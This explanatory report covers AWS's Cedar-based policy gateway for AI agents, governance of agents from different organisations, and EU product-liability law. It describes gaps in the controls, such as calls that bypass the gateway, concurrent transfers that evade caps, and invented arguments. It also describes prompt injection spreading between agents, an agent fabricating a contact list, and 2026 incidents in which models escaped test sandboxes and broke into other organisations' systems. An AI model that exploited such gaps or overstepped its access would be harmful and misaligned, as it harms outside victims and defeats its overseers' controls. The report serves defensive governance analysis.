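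5. The gateway passes a permitted call to the tool. If the engine refuses the call, the tool never receives it.

This is regimentation, which AWS places outside the agent because it treats the language model as an untrusted actor. Prompt instructions can fail if an attacker inserts contrary ones or the model makes something up.

Customers can also log the engine's decisions without enforcing them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*. This is useful for testing new rules, but if a firm forgets to switch enforcement on, the engine will log violations without blocking them.

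### A rule about refunds

A Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid". It then specifies who is acting (the principal), the action, what the action is on (the resource) and any further conditions. This rule is a slightly simplified version of one that AWS published:

```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"shop"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
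  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The rule allows a logged-in user with the role "refund-agent" to make refunds of less than 200 through the shop's gateway. Suppose this is the only rule, and an agent working for such a user requests a refund of 150. The principal, action and resource match and the conditions are true, so the gateway permits the call. If the agent requests 250, the last condition is false. The gateway then refuses because no rule permits the refund, even though none forbids it.

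### Four claims about safety

Press coverage of AWS's tools tends to merge several claims. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, writes that a newer AWS service, Greenlight, uses logic to prove that agents will always follow their rules. Four separate claims are involved:

- Cedar has a mathematical model, and its developers have proved properties of that model.
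- A solver can find contradictions and excess permissions in a customer's rules.
- The gateway applies the rules to all traffic that passes through it.
- The agents behave safely.

Published research supports the claim about Cedar. *Cedar* (2024), a paper by the language's developers, describes a model of the language in the proof checker Lean and proofs of important properties of its design, including that a "forbid" rule whose conditions hold always overrides a "permit" rule. Customers use a separate program written in the programming language Rust. The developers test this program against the Lean model but have not proved that the two always agree (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). This is strong evidence by the standards of commercial software, but the two could still differ in an untested case.

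Cedar can also work as designed and still surprise the author of a rule, because it ignores any rule that causes an error. Ignoring a "permit" rule is cautious, since the request loses a permission, but ignoring a "forbid" rule removes a protection. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below 500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. If a request for a refund below 500 arrived without an order date, the "forbid" rule would cause an error and Cedar would permit the refund.

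AgentCore validates rules in advance by comparing them with a description of each tool's arguments, which should expose any rule that relies on an argument the agent may leave out. Validation is optional in Cedar itself, according to its documentation, so a firm that uses the language elsewhere has to remember to run it.

### What the solver can find

A solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. Cedar has no loops or stored state, so its developers could translate rules into formulas exactly. The solver can therefore consider every possible request, not just the ones a tester thinks of. AWS gives examples of mistakes it detects:

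- A rule requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, so it never permits anything. Its author wrote "and" instead of "or".
- A rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which covers every order.
- One rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The "permit" rule has no effect.

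The solver can also compare two versions of a rule. Suppose the old version permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The rule is longer and may look stricter. Let *q* be the number of items and *L* mean that the order includes limited-edition products. The solver looks for an order that the new version permits and the old one does not:

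[*q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200)] ∧ ¬[*q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*]

This simplifies to

*L* ∧ 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200

The edit therefore allows discounts on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, such as AWS's example of 73. Someone who tested only orders of 30 and 300 items would have found no difference between the versions. The solver's output shows that the new version is more permissive, and someone at the firm has to decide whether that was intended.

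### Enforced rules and safe conduct

The evidence for the gateway is weaker than the evidence for Cedar. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS's description of its own product, states that the service intercepts all agent traffic through its gateways and evaluates each request before allowing access to a tool. The Cedar proofs do not cover the software that receives requests, checks login tokens and blocks calls, but a customer can test that software by sending calls that the rules forbid.

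None of this evidence shows that the agents behave safely. An agent could refund 150 to a customer who was not entitled to it, or give a customer false information about a warranty, without breaking the refund rule. AWS's guide to writing rules in an extension of Cedar, *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, lists requirements that Policy cannot enforce. One is that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest, which AWS assigns to the agent's instructions, evaluation and training. Policy can block a note that contains a Social Security number, but it cannot remove the number. It also cannot forbid transfers at weekends, because the language cannot refer to days of the week.

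Some rules now depend on estimates. In June 2026 AWS added content checks, which *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes as a defence against planted instructions and leaks of sensitive data. One check estimates how likely a text is to contain a Social Security number, and a rule can block the text if the score is at least 0.2. The gateway applies that threshold the same way every time, but the score may be wrong. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) similarly points out that when AWS calls Greenlight "deterministic", the word describes how the service enforces rules, not whether the rules are right.

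### Calls outside the gateway

If a developer gives an agent a password for the refund database, the agent can change the database without going through the gateway, and Policy will neither block nor record the change. This breaks Ferrando's condition that every action must pass through the monitor, and analysing the rules will not reveal the problem.

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview on 1 December 2026, partly addresses this. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents, and a solver checks them for conflicts and for routes to resources the agent should not reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default. It can send approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent runs. Support for multi-agent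 systems is planned but not yet available.

Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS in *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), notes that Greenlight's permission check covers only the gateway and the running agent that the customer specifies. According to AWS's documentation, the check does not rule out the agent reaching another gateway. The analysis also assumes that tools accurately report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", a rule that relies on it will let the next call through.

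### Facts and history missing from the request

A standard Cedar rule in AgentCore uses the current time and the request, which contains the user's identity and the tool's arguments. Unlike the airline checks that Reddy and colleagues tested, it cannot look up a booking's fare in the database. In AWS's rule about refunds after 90 days, the language model supplies the order date as an argument. If the model invents a recent date, the rule will not block the refund, so the refund tool needs its own check.

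Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so the rule with the limit of 200 would permit ten refunds of 150 on the same order. In August 2026 AWS added temporal policies, which use Dogwood, the extension of Cedar, and can refer to an agent's earlier calls. A bank could use them to permit a transfer only if an identity check for the same account succeeded in the previous 15 minutes, or only to an account that an earlier lookup returned.

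According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, which make rules depend on history, so a firm that uses these conditions loses some of the formal checking that distinguished the product. Greenlight may restore part of that checking. Dickson says that Greenlight's solver works through possible sequences of calls before the rules take effect, although some questions produce no answer.

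Temporal rules can also fail when calls overlap. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check, so all three pass and $6,000 leaves the account. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway refuses it. But counting requests also means that failed attempts use up the allowance. If a transfer of $3,000 fails for a technical reason, a second attempt brings the total to $6,000, and the gateway refuses it although no money has moved.

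The history covers only one session, and the customer's application controls when a session begins. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. No rule can use history more than 24 hours old, and changing a temporal rule ends the open sessions, which resets their totals to zero.

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway ties each session to the caller's identity, so two callers have separate histories even if they use the same session number. If the two purchasing agents that split an order for 18,000 log in separately, each history will show only 9,000, and a rule that caps total spending at 10,000 will permit both orders. If instead both agents are working on one employee's request inside AgentCore, the session and the employee's identity travel with their calls, so the rule can add the orders together. This works only within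 a single AWS account and region. The firm's joint limit therefore depends on both the rule and how its developers set up logins and sessions.

### Who answers for the rules

AWS offers a language model that turns a company's written policies into Dogwood rules. A validator then confirms that each rule is well formed and refers to tools and arguments that exist. AWS accepts that this does not establish whether the rule means what its author intended, and leaves that judgement to the policy document's owner. For example, "no more than three transfers per hour" could apply to each caller or to each account. If a refund tool measures amounts in cents, the limit of 200 is only two dollars. The refund rule also permits an amount of −500, which a carelessly written tool might process as a charge.

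The gateway's logs help with the information phase of accountability. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* says the log includes the context of each decision, so a reviewer can find out why the gateway blocked a call. After a disputed refund, this context could show whether the gateway correctly applied a bad rule or the agent made a poor decision within a good one. The log does not show why the language model proposed the refund. If the rule required a supervisor's approval, the history can show that the approval tool returned "approved", but not whether the supervisor read the request.

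Detailed traces of temporal rules are available only after the customer turns on tracing. One field in these traces shows that the engine evaluated temporal rules for a request, but not whether any of those rules determined the decision.

Customers choose the rules, so they are responsible for what the rules permit, while AWS is responsible for whether the gateway works as described. A firm should therefore record who approved each rule and why, because a refund can comply with a rule that should have been written differently. It should also record who decides which systems the agents can reach without the gateway.

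### Evidence from outside AWS

There appear to be no public independent evaluations of Policy and no public reports of it failing. AWS says its automated checks make rules drafted by a language model significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. It also has not published how often the gateway blocks harmful or harmless calls in practice.

The closest independent evidence is Reddy and colleagues' airline study, but its most useful check relied on the booking records, which a standard Cedar rule cannot read. The lack of reported failures is also weak evidence that the service is reliable, because when a badly written rule lets a harmful call through, the only trace may be an ordinary entry in a customer's private log.

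## When agents belong to different organisations

A company can use a service like AWS's to set rules for its own agents, but not for the agents of its suppliers, customers or competitors. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, their study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues work out which safeguards remain when agents from several organisations deal with one another, and who can apply them. They distinguish three levels, according to how much governance any two interacting agents have in common:

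- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and sets the rules for all of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment. They either agree on rules together or accept those of a platform's operator.
- In open environments, agents meet without any common authority, and shared rules are voluntary.

An organisation's level depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. An organisation can also change level by accident. A firm that builds a chat service for human customers no longer governs the whole system once a customer sends an AI agent to use it.

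Much of the framework is designed for systems that hardly exist yet. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across its business functions through explicit protocols. In many of their examples of agents negotiating with other businesses, the other side is still mostly human.

### A claims agent at each level

Insurers already use agents for simple claims, as Allianz does with a system called Nemo. Suppose an insurer has an intake agent and a claims agent that assesses claims for damaged cars. The intake agent reads the customer's documents and sends the claims agent a structured record with details such as the policy number, date and amount. If a field is empty, the claims agent can ask for the missing fact instead of guessing. The insurer can read every message, stop either agent and search both agents' logs after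 a mistake.

The insurer then joins a platform where repair firms' agents quote for jobs. It can no longer inspect the other agent's instructions, model or logs. The two sides can misunderstand each other even when their agents share a message format. For example, the insurer may use "authorised" to mean that a repairer can inspect the car, while the repairer takes it as permission to start work. The platform's rules can define the word. They can also set a cancellation period, which matters because the insurer cannot reverse a deal on its own once the repairer has ordered parts.

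Finally, the insurer lets the agent accept claims and quotes from anyone on the internet. The agent may not be able to tell whether a sender is a person or a program, or who the sender represents. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent for these conditions. The insurer can restrict the agent to a narrow task, such as turning documents into structured records, and treat everything the agent receives as untrusted. Or the insurer can give the agent more freedom and join voluntary schemes through which agents prove who they represent, although these help only with other agents that have joined.

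| | Inside the insurer | Shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the interactions? | The insurer sees all of them | Each firm sees its own side; the operator may see what crosses the platform | Each party sees only its own side |
| Who can stop an agent? | The insurer | The agent's owner; the operator can also suspend it from the platform | The agent's owner, if there still is one in control |
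| Who can investigate? | The insurer | The firms together, if they have agreed to combine their records | Nobody has access to the whole record |
| Which controls has the insurer lost? | None in principle | Direct control of other firms' agents, and the power to reverse a deal alone | Also binding common rules, guaranteed identities and platform-wide monitoring |

### Four practices that weaken

Reid and colleagues follow four governance practices through the levels: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

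Attribution means establishing which agents caused an outcome and whom they were acting for. Inside the insurer, this mainly requires good logs and a named owner for each agent, though some harms arise from many reasonable actions and have no single culprit. On the platform, each firm logs only what happens in its own systems. The firms can join their logs if they share a system of identities and each firm signs its part cryptographically. A signature commits the firm to its record but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. On the open internet, a log may lead only to a name that its user has abandoned.

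Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts with its owner's permission. Even inside one firm, an agent without permission to make payments can ask one that has it, and the second agent may wrongly assume that someone approved the request. The remedy is to check permission again at each important step. Reid and colleagues give an example between firms. A buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

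Oversight means people can follow what the agents do and intervene. Inside the insurer, the main danger is that reviewers face so many decisions that they approve them by reflex. The insurer can measure this by inserting known bad claims and counting how many the reviewers catch. On the platform, a fraudster might claim for the same car from several insurers, and no insurer would see the pattern in its own records. Pooling information can help without exposing customers. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The open internet has no operator between the agents to collect such information.

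Evaluation means testing whether the system is fit for its purpose, before and during use. The insurer can assemble its own agents in a test environment, feed them corrupted messages and see whether they recover. It can include a repair firm's agent only if that firm takes part. Otherwise it could build an imitation, but the test would then depend on guesses about how the real agent behaves. An unknown agent on the internet may behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Test results also go out of date as new agents arrive.

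### Three failures and the evidence for them

Evidence is easiest to find for failures among a few agents. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents built on models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with that name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

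This was a single incident with models that are now old, so it cannot show how often such errors occur. But these agents used different models, so it is a reason not to rely on a mixture of models to catch mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with their source, so that an agent can tell a real contact list from an empty file another agent has just made.

A second failure involves planted instructions that spread from agent to agent. A repair quote might contain hidden text telling the claims agent to copy the text into its summary, where the insurer's payment agent would read it. The first step has been shown in an experiment by Qu and colleagues (2026, cited by Reid and colleagues), who hid instructions in the documentation of add-on skills and got past the defences of four major agent frameworks. Attackers also try this in practice. Riegler and Gautam counted 506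 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though this figure doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Reid and colleagues also describe an infection reaching dozens of unconnected organisations within hours, but this scenario is hypothetical.

The third failure is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Suppose the claims agent chooses repairers by reputation. A dishonest firm could register 50 agents that all recommend it, so that it looks popular. A few people can easily run a large number of agents. Security researchers found that Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents each, though running many agents is not in itself dishonest.

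Reid and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that even one dishonest agent can do damage. Adding a persuasive one to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The attack on a reputation system is an extrapolation from this result and from fake reviews in online shops. The more dramatic possibilities they raise, such as agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown or come to control the registries other agents rely on, also rest mainly on reasoning. They say that agents have not been observed capturing such infrastructure at scale.

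### What nobody can yet provide

Agent identity needs a new institution more than new technology. Standards already exist for decentralised identifiers, which need no central registry, and for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that others can check. But no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with encrypted websites, where Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service, made certificates almost universal. Nobody has the funding and standing to do the same for agents. Cancelling a credential is also hard without a central body to notify everyone who might rely on it. Short expiry dates help, but they are awkward for an agent that runs for months.

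Testing needs a shared arena where firms can enter their agents and observe them over long periods. Building one is hard because the agents adapt to each other. Testing is also expensive because testers must repeat each run many times, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with every added agent. Simplified simulations cost less, but testers may learn little from them about the real system.

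Oversight is difficult for both technical and political reasons. Agents may develop shorthand that is more efficient than ordinary language but that people cannot read. If a failure spread through several marketplaces and registries, their operators would need to stop it together. They have no forum for agreeing on this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other people's business by mistake.

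### The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo

A memo published in September 2026 covers much of the same ground but is organised around what people should do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* grew out of a workshop of 40 experts that the foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It sets out five areas for action:

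- Identify: create standard agent identifiers and registries of models.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including for conflict and collusion.
- Monitor: watch systems continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
- Report: establish ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

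The first three largely match the Australian study's attribution, evaluation and oversight. The last differs most clearly, because Reid and colleagues avoid policy recommendations and leave legal incentives to lawyers and regulators, whereas the memo treats them as part of the solution. Incentives matter for controls that benefit everyone except the firm paying for them. For example, a repair firm has little reason to report its agent's near-misses unless its insurer or a large customer requires it.

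The Australian study is more specific than the memo about who can apply each control. That question was still on the agenda a week after the foundation announced the memo, when it held a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The memo gives reasons to act on controls that the study finds no single organisation can provide.

### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

The most detailed proposal for agent identifiers comes from Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), based on a workshop in August. They point to a recent attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents acting autonomously. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI, but the victims of an untraceable agent would have nobody to hold to account. Under the proposal, a repair firm's agent would work as follows:

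1. The firm registers the agent with an independent registry, which records who is responsible for it.
2. The agent receives a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's number plate, this means little without access to the register.
3. When the agent contacts the insurer, the insurer decides how much to check. It might ignore the identifier before giving a price list, but ask what the agent is permitted to do before agreeing to a large repair.
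4. If the agent causes harm, a legal process can lead to disclosure of the owner and other sensitive records, which a neutral third party may hold.

The registry must also keep track of agents that split, merge or copy themselves. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) offers ships as a model, which broadcast their position, speed and ownership so that others can avoid them. Agents differ most from ships in how they multiply and combine, since an agent can be copied many times in a minute.

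An identifier establishes who is responsible for an agent, but to establish what the agent did, investigators need logs that they can combine. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that has published common conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls. If the insurer and the repairer both use these conventions, an investigator can follow a disputed repair from one log to the other. The conventions do not oblige either firm to hand over its log, so the platform's rules would have to require it.

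Incident reports would let other firms learn from a failure. Existing public databases mostly contain failures that were already public, which tend to be dramatic. Reid and colleagues want to capture the subtler failures that companies find internally and don't disclose. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI developers regularly publish a "deployment card", perhaps every quarter, with figures such as how often agents cheated, tried to escape or attempted to collude. They expect this to be cheap because developers already have most of the data. But developers that look harder for misconduct will find more of it, so careful companies could look worse unless everyone measures in the same way.

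### Privacy, cost and control of the registry

An agent's records can reveal a lot about its owner, such as what they buy and where they travel. Pseudonymous identifiers hide this from most businesses the agent deals with, but the registry could still link the records. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, supports monitoring agents but says questions about the flow of private data remain unresolved.

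Privacy also conflicts with defence against Sybil attacks. To discount 50 recommendations from one firm's agents, a reputation system must detect that they share an owner, which pseudonyms can conceal. A registry could reveal whether two agents have the same owner without naming the owner. This would still leak information, since someone could check many pairs and work out the size of a company's fleet.

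Part of the burden falls on people who don't use agents, because they may have to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues would limit this burden by requiring more identification for riskier actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They think the scheme could start through voluntary adoption, without new laws. But criminals would not volunteer, so the scheme would deter few attacks until banks, cloud companies and other important services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

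Whoever ran the registry would then have considerable power. They could shut a company's agents out of the market by refusing or cancelling an identifier, much as Tomašev and colleagues feared of a central enforcement system. Several competing registries would reduce the danger, but they would have to recognise one another's identifiers and pass on cancellations quickly. Reid and colleagues warn that incompatible systems could tie companies to a single vendor. Identity is a much easier problem for an insurer and a few dozen repair firms than on the open internet, because the platform can keep its own register.

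### Standards and programmes in late 2026

Payments are further along than most other uses of agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and that Visa and Stripe launched equivalent services over the same period. With Agent Pay, a cardholder can authorise an agent to buy something, and the shop and the banks can all recognise that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues list it among the early uses of agents in open environments.

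General standards are at an earlier stage. NIST, the US government's standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that includes research on identity and security. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents (Biometric Update, *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the project may lead to a demonstration and that none of this work is binding, though such frameworks often influence regulators and buyers. NIST has since published two articles on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) explains why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) appeared in late October.

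In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Industry bodies working on their own schemes include GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, according to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (2026).

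Other governments have concentrated on guidance. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and cybersecurity agencies from several countries have issued joint advice on adopting agents carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that these documents and work in the United States and China all treat interaction between agents as a risk of its own. The Chinese report, for example, lists agents that spread one another's false statements, deadlock over conflicting goals or overload shared resources. None of these programmes yet gives the insurer a reliable way to find out who owns an unknown agent.

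## European law when AI agents harm outsiders

A business may buy an AI agent that runs on one company's model inside another company's software and follows instructions the business wrote. If the agent harms a stranger, that person has no contract with any of the three and probably cannot tell which of them made the mistake. Two European laws are relevant here. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective products, which now include software. The AI Act lets the European Commission investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose models, but a fine does not compensate the victim.

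### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that first reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its manufacturer was careless. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It excludes free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

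Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property used only for work, or for data used even partly for work. Financial loss alone is not enough. The firm whose two agents split an order for 18,000 could not claim, and neither could customers who overpaid because pricing agents colluded.

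A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can learn after its sale and how connected products are likely to affect it. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour, such as an LLM agent, remains liable for harm which that behaviour causes.

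### A burst pipe

Suppose a letting company uses an AI agent to arrange maintenance in its flats. A German software firm sells the agent, which runs on an American developer's model, and the letting company wrote the agent's instructions. During a frost, the agent asks a heating company's agent to "shut down" the heating in an empty flat, meaning the low setting that keeps pipes from freezing. The heating company's agent, which the company built for its own use, switches the boiler off. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins €8,000 worth of furniture belonging to Eva, who lives downstairs.

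If both agents are new enough for the Directive to apply, Eva's claim would go as follows:

1. She shows that she suffered a type of damage that the law covers. Her own furniture qualifies, but the desks in an office next door would not.
2. She identifies the manufacturers. The software firm is one. The heating company is another, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The American developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the letting agent defective, and in that case Eva can also pursue the model's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The letting company probably isn't a manufacturer unless it put its own name on the agent or substantially modified it.
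3. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a plumber's report and the boiler's temperature record. The court can then order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, including logs, in a form she can understand. It must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
4. She proves that a product was defective. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
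5. She proves that the defect caused the damage. The court presumes this if the damage is typical of the defect, as a burst pipe is of a heating controller with no frost protection.
6. She collects the money. If the software firm and the heating company are both liable, she can recover the full €8,000 from either, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other.

If technical complexity makes the fourth or fifth step excessively difficult, Eva only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The defendants can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

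Because of the sixth step, Eva does not have to identify the single decisive error, which current methods of analysing agents' logs often misidentify. The companies may still need to identify it when they divide the cost among themselves.

### Logs and checks as evidence

No court has yet applied the new rules to an AI agent, but their wording suggests how a judge might treat the records in Eva's case.

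| Record | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Both companies' message logs | Establish what one agent requested and what the other did |
| An alarm from the heating company's monitor, which detected the frost risk but did not block the shutdown | Strong evidence of a defect, since the software detected the danger and went ahead |
| Earlier tests in which "shut down" caused the same confusion | Evidence that the companies could have foreseen the problem |
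| A passed check that the letting agent had permission to contact the heating company | Little help to the software firm, because permission was not the problem |
| A proof that the heating agent switches off boilers only on request | Rules out a spontaneous shutdown, but not a defect |
| No means of logging, where the law requires it | The court presumes a defect |

The proof that a product meets its company's specification is of limited use because the legal test is the safety the public can expect. A specification that omits frost protection has a requirement gap, and a product that meets it perfectly may still be defective.

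Detailed logs can therefore help the other side. Where no law requires a log, a company might be tempted to record less, since a court cannot order it to disclose a record that never existed. But without those records, it would struggle to rebut a presumption against it or to show that another company made the mistake.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Individual countries may restrict this defence. A manufacturer can normally also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. If the American developer updated its model in January and the update caused the confusion, the software firm could not avoid liability by arguing that it sold the agent in December. The developer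 could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from how the software firm designed the agent around the model.

The companies might still be liable if someone planted the instructions. If an attacker exploited a security defect to send the shutdown request, the Directive does not let the manufacturer pay less on the ground that the attacker was also to blame.

The companies might instead argue that each agent was safe and only the combination failed. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, so this argument looks weak when one agent arranges maintenance and the other controls boilers. It would be stronger if the agents belonged to strangers and interacted on the open internet. If the court found neither product defective, Eva would get nothing under the Directive, even though the two agents together had ruined her furniture.

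### National law

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to bring into force by 9 December. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria was late; five days before the deadline, its government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

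The delay matters because a directive does not normally create duties between private parties by itself. Until Austria acts, a victim there would have to rely mainly on existing Austrian law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. The Commission can also act against late governments. In September it gave countries that had missed deadlines for other directives two months to respond to formal notices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

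### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce the risks they pose. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

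After Eva's flood, the Commission could use these powers to question the American developer, but not the letting company. It would check whether the developer had breached its duties under the Act, and could find a breach even if nobody had been harmed. A developer that had met all those duties might still owe Eva compensation.

### Agents that left their test environments

During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The organisations affected by OpenAI's models found out in a different way from those affected by Anthropic's.

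Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not kept the records and chosen to search them.

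Anthropic traced the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environment, about whether the models had internet access. It wrote that it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was accepting responsibility for preventing a repeat, which is different from accepting liability for the damage.

At first, outsiders could do little more than ask for answers. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who leads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, called on OpenAI to share far more detail. OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour, and Anthropic was arranging a review by METR. These reviewers are independent, but their access depends on the companies' cooperation.

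The Commission can act without the companies' consent. Its AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

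### Does the exemption for research apply?

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during tests. The exemption makes sense because developers test models before release to find out what they can do, and heavy regulation could discourage that testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could nonetheless count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

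The wording allows both readings. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Neither company intended to test its models on real organisations, but both did so in effect. The Commission would have a stronger case if intention does not matter, or if a model was already on the market at the time of the test, since the developer's duties for that model would have begun. Its case is weakest for a prototype that the developer never intended to release, as OpenAI says of the one it used alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

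The victims cannot claim under the Directive either, because they are organisations and because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. They would have to rely on other law, such as national negligence rules.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

A proposed American law, the SAFE AI Act, would put more of the burden on developers. It would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). If "third parties" includes companies, Hugging Face could have a claim under such a rule that it lacks under the European one. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

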